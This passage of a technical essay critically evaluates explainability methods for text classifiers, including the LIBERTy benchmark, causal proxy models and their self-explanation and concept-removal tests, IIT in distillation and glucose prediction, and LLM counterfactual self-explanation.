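All these scores use N's response to a human edit as the correct answer. Toker and colleagues object that such a test measures how well a method imitates human editing. Human editors and language models both tend to change the original text only slightly, so their versions resemble each other whether or not they match what the original writer would have written.

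The *LIBERTy* benchmark avoids human edits by specifying the process that produces the texts. It covers interviews with nurses about their work, posts on a medical forum and personal statements from job applicants. A set of equations determines each person's attributes, with some random noise. GPT-4o then writes the text from those attributes, a persona and a template. To produce a counterfactual, the program keeps the noise, persona and template, changes one attribute, recalculates every attribute that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. In one example, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moves her from psychiatry to intensive care, because the equations let gender influence department.

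The two approaches from Gat and colleagues rank in the opposite order on this benchmark. Toker and colleagues average the L2, cosine and NormDiff errors across three datasets and five explained models. The mean error is 0.55 for counterfactuals written by a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.34 for the best matching method, which fine-tunes a network to predict the same label as N and uses that network's hidden values to find similar texts.

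The reversal also limits where a proof by Gat and colleagues applies. They showed that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank concept changes in the right order if the approximations give the correct output on average. In *LIBERTy*, Gemini's counterfactuals agreed with the true order only 49% of the time, compared with 74% for the best matching method. The proof may be sound, but its condition evidently doesn't hold for these texts.

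*LIBERTy* is also biased, in its case towards matching. Gemini had to guess how a nurse's gender affects her department under equations that Toker and colleagues had simplified or made up, whereas matching picks from texts that those equations produced. The researchers acknowledge that the texts are synthetic and the equations only approximate reality, but argue that this doesn't matter for testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Their argument is a good reason to use the benchmark to test explanations, but a weaker reason to expect the same ranking on text written by people.

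Toker and colleagues tested eight methods, but not causal proxy models. They chose methods that had done well on CEBaB and had user-friendly code, so the omission is not evidence that proxies fail. Their criticism applies to the proxies' best scores. The same pool of crowdworkers, following the same instructions, wrote the edits for both training and testing, so a proxy could lower its error by learning how these editors tend to change a review. The criticism applies less to the scores with sampled counterfactuals, because those proxies did not train on human edits. The edits only helped to decide when to stop training and, for the hidden-state proxy, which layer and block size to use. These proxies still did better than the earlier methods, so imitating the editors probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

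A proxy would need some changes to compete on *LIBERTy*. The benchmark provides 500 texts per dataset for training an explanation method, but no counterfactuals, so only sampled pairs are possible. A nurse's seven attributes have 3,456 combinations, compared with 81 for a restaurant review, so few pairs of texts would match on all attributes but one. Such pairs would also train the proxy to predict the wrong effect, because gender influences a nurse's department and the pairs hold department fixed. To capture the effect of gender, the pairs would have to match only on attributes that gender doesn't influence, such as age and race.

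## Can the proxy replace the model it explains?

Wu and colleagues argue that a company that has trained a proxy P could stop using N and let P both rate reviews and explain the ratings. P rates reviews about as accurately as N, and it can predict how its own output would change if a concept in the review were different. In the abstract of the ICML version, they conclude that P "can simply replace" N.

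### P is about as accurate as N

Wu and colleagues measure accuracy with macro-F1, which starts from two proportions for each star rating. Precision is the share of the reviews given that rating that deserve it. Recall is the share of the reviews deserving it that get it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose human raters gave two stars to 80 reviews, and a classifier gives two stars to 100 reviews, including 60 of those 80. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 for two stars is 0.67. Macro-F1, where higher is better, is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five star ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one.

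| Classifier | N | Input-based proxy, sampled | Hidden-state proxy, sampled | Input-based proxy, human-written | Hidden-state proxy, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Of the 16 proxies, five score higher than N, five score the same and six score lower. The hidden-state proxy trained on human-written counterfactuals averages 0.67 over the four classifiers, compared with 0.66 for N, which supports the claim of comparable accuracy for this variant. The claim is weaker for the LSTM, where the input-based proxy trained on human-written counterfactuals scores 0.06 lower than N.

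Two classifiers can also have the same macro-F1 and make different mistakes. A company that has spent months checking N's behaviour would want to know how often P gives a review a different rating, which macro-F1 doesn't measure.

### The gains for GPT-2 have several possible causes

The largest gain is for GPT-2, from 0.65 to 0.68, which is more than the variation between training runs. This does not show that learning about counterfactuals makes a better classifier, because the version of P trained on human-written counterfactuals had almost seven times as many different texts in its training data as N. For the extra texts, P was trained only on N's outputs, not on human star ratings, but imitating a model on more texts can still improve the imitator.

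More text can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-2 proxy trained on sampled counterfactuals reached 0.67 with the same 1,755 reviews as N. The hidden-state proxy also learns from human concept labels, which N's training did not use. The labels seem to matter little, since removing the label loss lowers the GPT-2 score only from 0.68 to 0.67. The remaining possible explanations are the swap loss and the additional training.

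A copy of N trained on the same texts with the mimic loss alone would help to separate these causes. The closest thing in the paper is the version without the swap loss, which keeps the mimic and label losses. Its macro-F1 is 0.58 for GPT-2 and only 0.39 for RoBERTa. These scores could mean that the swap loss protects accuracy, but they could also result from the stopping rule, which uses the cosine error. That rule could have picked a version of the network that gave nearly the same output on every review and so rated them badly.

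### Does interchange intervention training improve performance elsewhere?

The Stanford AI Lab post summarises a 2022 experiment in distillation, which trains a small language model to imitate a larger one. Adding an IIT objective to the usual distillation objectives improved the small model's predictions of Wikipedia text and its scores on two sets of language tasks, GLUE and CoNLL-2003. The post calls these results preliminary. The experiment compared small models distilled with and without IIT, so it doesn't show that an imitator becomes better than the model it imitates.

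Results were more mixed in a study of diabetes. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) trained small networks to predict the blood glucose of simulated patients with type 1 diabetes at four times from 30 minutes to two hours after breakfast. They used 160 patients for training and 30 for testing. The causal knowledge came from a simulator with 13 equations for quantities such as glucose in the stomach and insulin in the liver. In the main design, the network had one module for each equation, and IIT trained each module to play the role of its equation.

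Esponera and Cinà first simplified the simulator by removing its feedback loops. IIT lowered the average error at all four times with this version, but with the regular simulator, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time. The sample was too small for a test of statistical significance. The best comparable network also did worse than earlier methods at most of the times that could be compared, although those methods were tested on different patients.

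They also warn that IIT will impose an incorrect causal model on a network just as it imposes a correct one. This matters for causal proxy models because the targets of the swap loss come from N. The simulator in the glucose study adds knowledge about how the body works, whereas the swap loss teaches P how N rates reviews, including N's mistakes. There is therefore little reason to expect the swap loss to make P more accurate than N.

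### A self-explanation score measures consistency

To test whether P can explain itself, Wu and colleagues replaced N with P in the effect error, so P has to predict how its own output changes between a review and a human-written edit of that review. Each cell in the table gives two L2 errors, first P's error in explaining N and then its error in explaining itself.

| Classifier | Input-based, sampled | Hidden-state, sampled | Input-based, human-written | Hidden-state, human-written |
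|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.42 | 0.45 → 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.47 → 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.41 | 0.41 → 0.38 | 0.41 → 0.36 |
| LSTM | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.41 | 0.52 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.42 |

Most scores support Wu and colleagues' claim that both kinds of proxy explain themselves better than they explain N. The exception is the input-based proxy trained on sampled pairs. For all four classifiers, its L2, cosine and NormDiff errors are the same in both tests to two decimal places, and its macro-F1 equals N's. The most likely reason is that without an extra token this proxy behaves almost exactly like N, so explaining itself and explaining N are the same task. A reporting error could also produce this pattern.

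The improvement in the other columns is harder to interpret than it looks. Written out for the input-based proxy, the two quantities in the test are:

actual effect on P = P(x′) − P(x)

predicted effect on P = P(x + token) − P(x)

The L2 error is the length of the difference between them. Both contain P(x), so it cancels:

L2 error = ‖P(x′) − P(x + token)‖

The same happens for the hidden-state proxy, which uses the swap instead of the token. P's output on the original review drops out, so the score only measures P's self-consistency, meaning whether P gives similar outputs on the edited review and on the original with a simulated change.

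A network that gave every review the same five probabilities would be useless as a classifier, but it would explain itself without error on this test. Its L2 error would be 0, and its NormDiff error would also be 0 because its actual and predicted effects would both have length zero.

When P explains N, N(x) likewise appears on both sides and cancels. But N's outputs on the edited reviews are fixed in that test, so P can't lower its error by becoming less responsive. It can in the self-explanation test, because there P supplies both the prediction and the correct answer.

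Macro-F1 is therefore needed alongside these scores. A classifier that gave every review the same rating would have a macro-F1 of about 0.08 if a quarter of the reviews deserved that rating. The proxies are all well above this, between 0.54 and 0.71. But the LSTM's hidden-state proxy trained on sampled pairs, which has the largest improvement in the table (from 0.64 to 0.41), also has a lower macro-F1, down from 0.60 to 0.56.

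P could lower its L2 error without changing its macro-F1 by spreading its probability more evenly over the five ratings. Macro-F1 depends only on which rating gets the highest probability, so it would not change if that rating stayed the same for each review, but the L2 error would tend to fall. Reporting the average size of P's own concept effects would reveal this, because those effects would shrink too.

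The cosine error ignores size. For the LSTM proxy just mentioned, it falls from 0.50 to 0.42, so at least part of the improvement is real. For the LSTM's input-based proxy trained on human-written counterfactuals, it rises from 0.45 to 0.50 even though the L2 error falls.

### The concept sites belong to P

The hidden-state proxy, P, has a block of values for food, another for service, and so on, but these blocks don't show how N represents those concepts. Training created the blocks, and the same swaps in the untrained copy of N barely changed its output. N may store its information about food across many layers, or never separate food from the general tone of a review.

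P can still predict N's behaviour well. If P predicts that a friendlier waiter would raise the probability of five stars by 0.3, we can test this by editing the review and running N on it. We can't test the claim that N has a "service block" in a similar way, because two networks can give the same outputs but compute them differently.

### Tracing words through a concept site

Wu and colleagues also used the blocks to ask which words matter for each concept. They adapted integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among the parts of its input. It starts from a blank text made only of padding and moves towards the real text in small steps. At each step, it measures the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each input value. The contribution of input value j is the average gradient multiplied by the total change in that value:

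contribution of j = (x_j − b_j) × average of ∂P/∂x_j along the path from b to x

Here b is the blank text and x is the real one. A word enters the network as a list of values, so its importance is the sum of those values' contributions.

The adapted version counts only the influence that passes through one concept's block, H. It replaces the gradient with a product of two others:

∂P/∂x_j through H = ∂P/∂H × ∂H/∂x_j

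The first factor is how strongly the output responds to the block, and the second is how strongly the block responds to the word. When H is the food block, the result shows how much "delicious" affects the rating through what P stores about food.

The demonstration uses one review, which complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the waiters and the "delicious pasta". All the networks predict a neutral rating for it. A positive score means the text pushes the output towards four or five stars through that block.

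| Network (BERT) | Ambiance | Food | Noise | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Proxy without the swap loss | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Proxy without the label loss | −0.24 | +1.11 | −0.98 | +1.16 |
| Full hidden-state proxy | −0.61 | −0.88 | −1.34 | +1.75 |

A reader of the review would expect negative scores for ambiance and noise and positive scores for food and service. The proxy without the label loss gets all four signs right. It highlights "loud" for noise and "friendly" for service, but it also wrongly counts "delicious" towards service. Wu and colleagues suggest that such mistakes could help with debugging.

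The main text shows that proxy. The full hidden-state proxy, whose accuracy the paper reports, appears only in the appendix. It gives food a score of −0.88, even though the review calls the pasta delicious. Its food score was between +0.62 and +1.54 after each of the first six passes through the training data, but negative in the finished model.

Perhaps the food block has picked up some of the complaints about the music and the decorations. The attribution method could also be at fault, since most of the points between a blank text and a real one don't correspond to any text. A single review isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, or to support the claim by Wu and colleagues that the blocks make P's behaviour on specific inputs "very easy to explain". A better test would be to compute the scores for every review in the test set and count how often each score's sign agrees with the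 human label for that concept.

### Making P ignore a concept

If P were deployed, its blocks could also be used to control it. A company might want a rating that doesn't depend on the food, or a hiring score that doesn't depend on gender. Wu and colleagues tried to remove the influence of food from the BERT proxy's ratings. They ran P on a review that expresses no verdict on the food, then copied the food block from that run into P's run on the review to be rated. The correlation between the human label for food and P's predicted rating fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for the other concepts also changed, a problem they leave for future research.

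Correlation is a poor measure of success here. When good food and good service go together, a model that ignored the food would still tend to give higher ratings to reviews that praise the food. The remaining correlation is not necessarily a failure, and some of the change in the other concepts may be harmless for the same reason. CEBaB's human edits allow a more direct test. With the food block replaced, P should give a review the same rating before and after an editor changes only what it says about the food.

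Partly reducing the influence of gender would not be enough in hiring. The architecture lets some information about a concept bypass its block, so a company could not assume that replacing the block had removed the concept's influence.

### If P is deployed, P is what needs explaining

Wu and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that the blocks describe only the proxy, P. Once P replaces the original model, N, nobody needs to know how N worked. The blocks are part of the deployed model, and swapping them changes its output. On this view, creating the blocks by training is an advantage, because it gives the company a model built to be explained.

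The reply works for future decisions, but it can't explain to an applicant why N rejected them last year, because P's blocks played no part in that decision. The reply also makes the self-explanation scores more important, and those still show a lot of error. The best L2 error for BERT is 0.38, which is almost half the size of a typical effect if P's concept effects are about as large as N's, roughly 0.8.

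Another option is to keep N and run an explainer beside it. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, training a concept-based explainer to imitate a black-box model. N still makes the predictions, so the explainer can't make them less accurate. But the explanations describe N only as well as the explainer imitates it, a problem that deploying P is meant to avoid.

### Asking a language model to explain itself

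A large language model can attempt to explain itself without special training when a user asks it to. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model answered a question about a text, then had to revise the text so that its own answer would change to a specified different one. The revision counted as a valid explanation if the model gave the specified answer when asked the question again about the revised text.

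On one-sentence film reviews, where the answer is positive or negative, six of the seven models produced valid revisions 84% to 99% of the time, and the smallest Llama model did so 42% of the time. On school mathematics problems, no model did so more than 13% of the time. In one example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had to revise a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would be 25. It changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it solved the new problem, it answered 26.

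These scores come from runs in which the model gave its final answer without the earlier conversation in its context. With the conversation included, validity on the mathematics problems rose to between 17% and 86%. The models were probably copying the target from the conversation, so a test of self-explanation should remove the target before the final answer.

The percentages can't be compared directly with the proxies' errors, because a proxy has to predict how a specified concept change affects all five probabilities, while a language model can change any part of the text to reach a single answer. On the film reviews, the valid revisions altered between 42% and 80% of the text on average, measured by edit distance. Rewriting most of a review may well reverse the answer, but it shows little about which part of the original mattered.

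The language-model test has one clear advantage over the L2 self-explanation score. Its target always differs from the first answer, so a model that gave the same answer to everything would score 0%, whereas its L2 score would be perfect. A similar test for P would use only reviews where a human edit changes P's most probable rating, and count how often P predicts the new one.

The seven models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, especially at mathematics, so their low scores on the school problems probably don't carry over to those models. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues suggest making counterfactual explanation part of language model training. Causal proxy models already do this for small classifiers, although their training targets come from N's outputs rather than P's.
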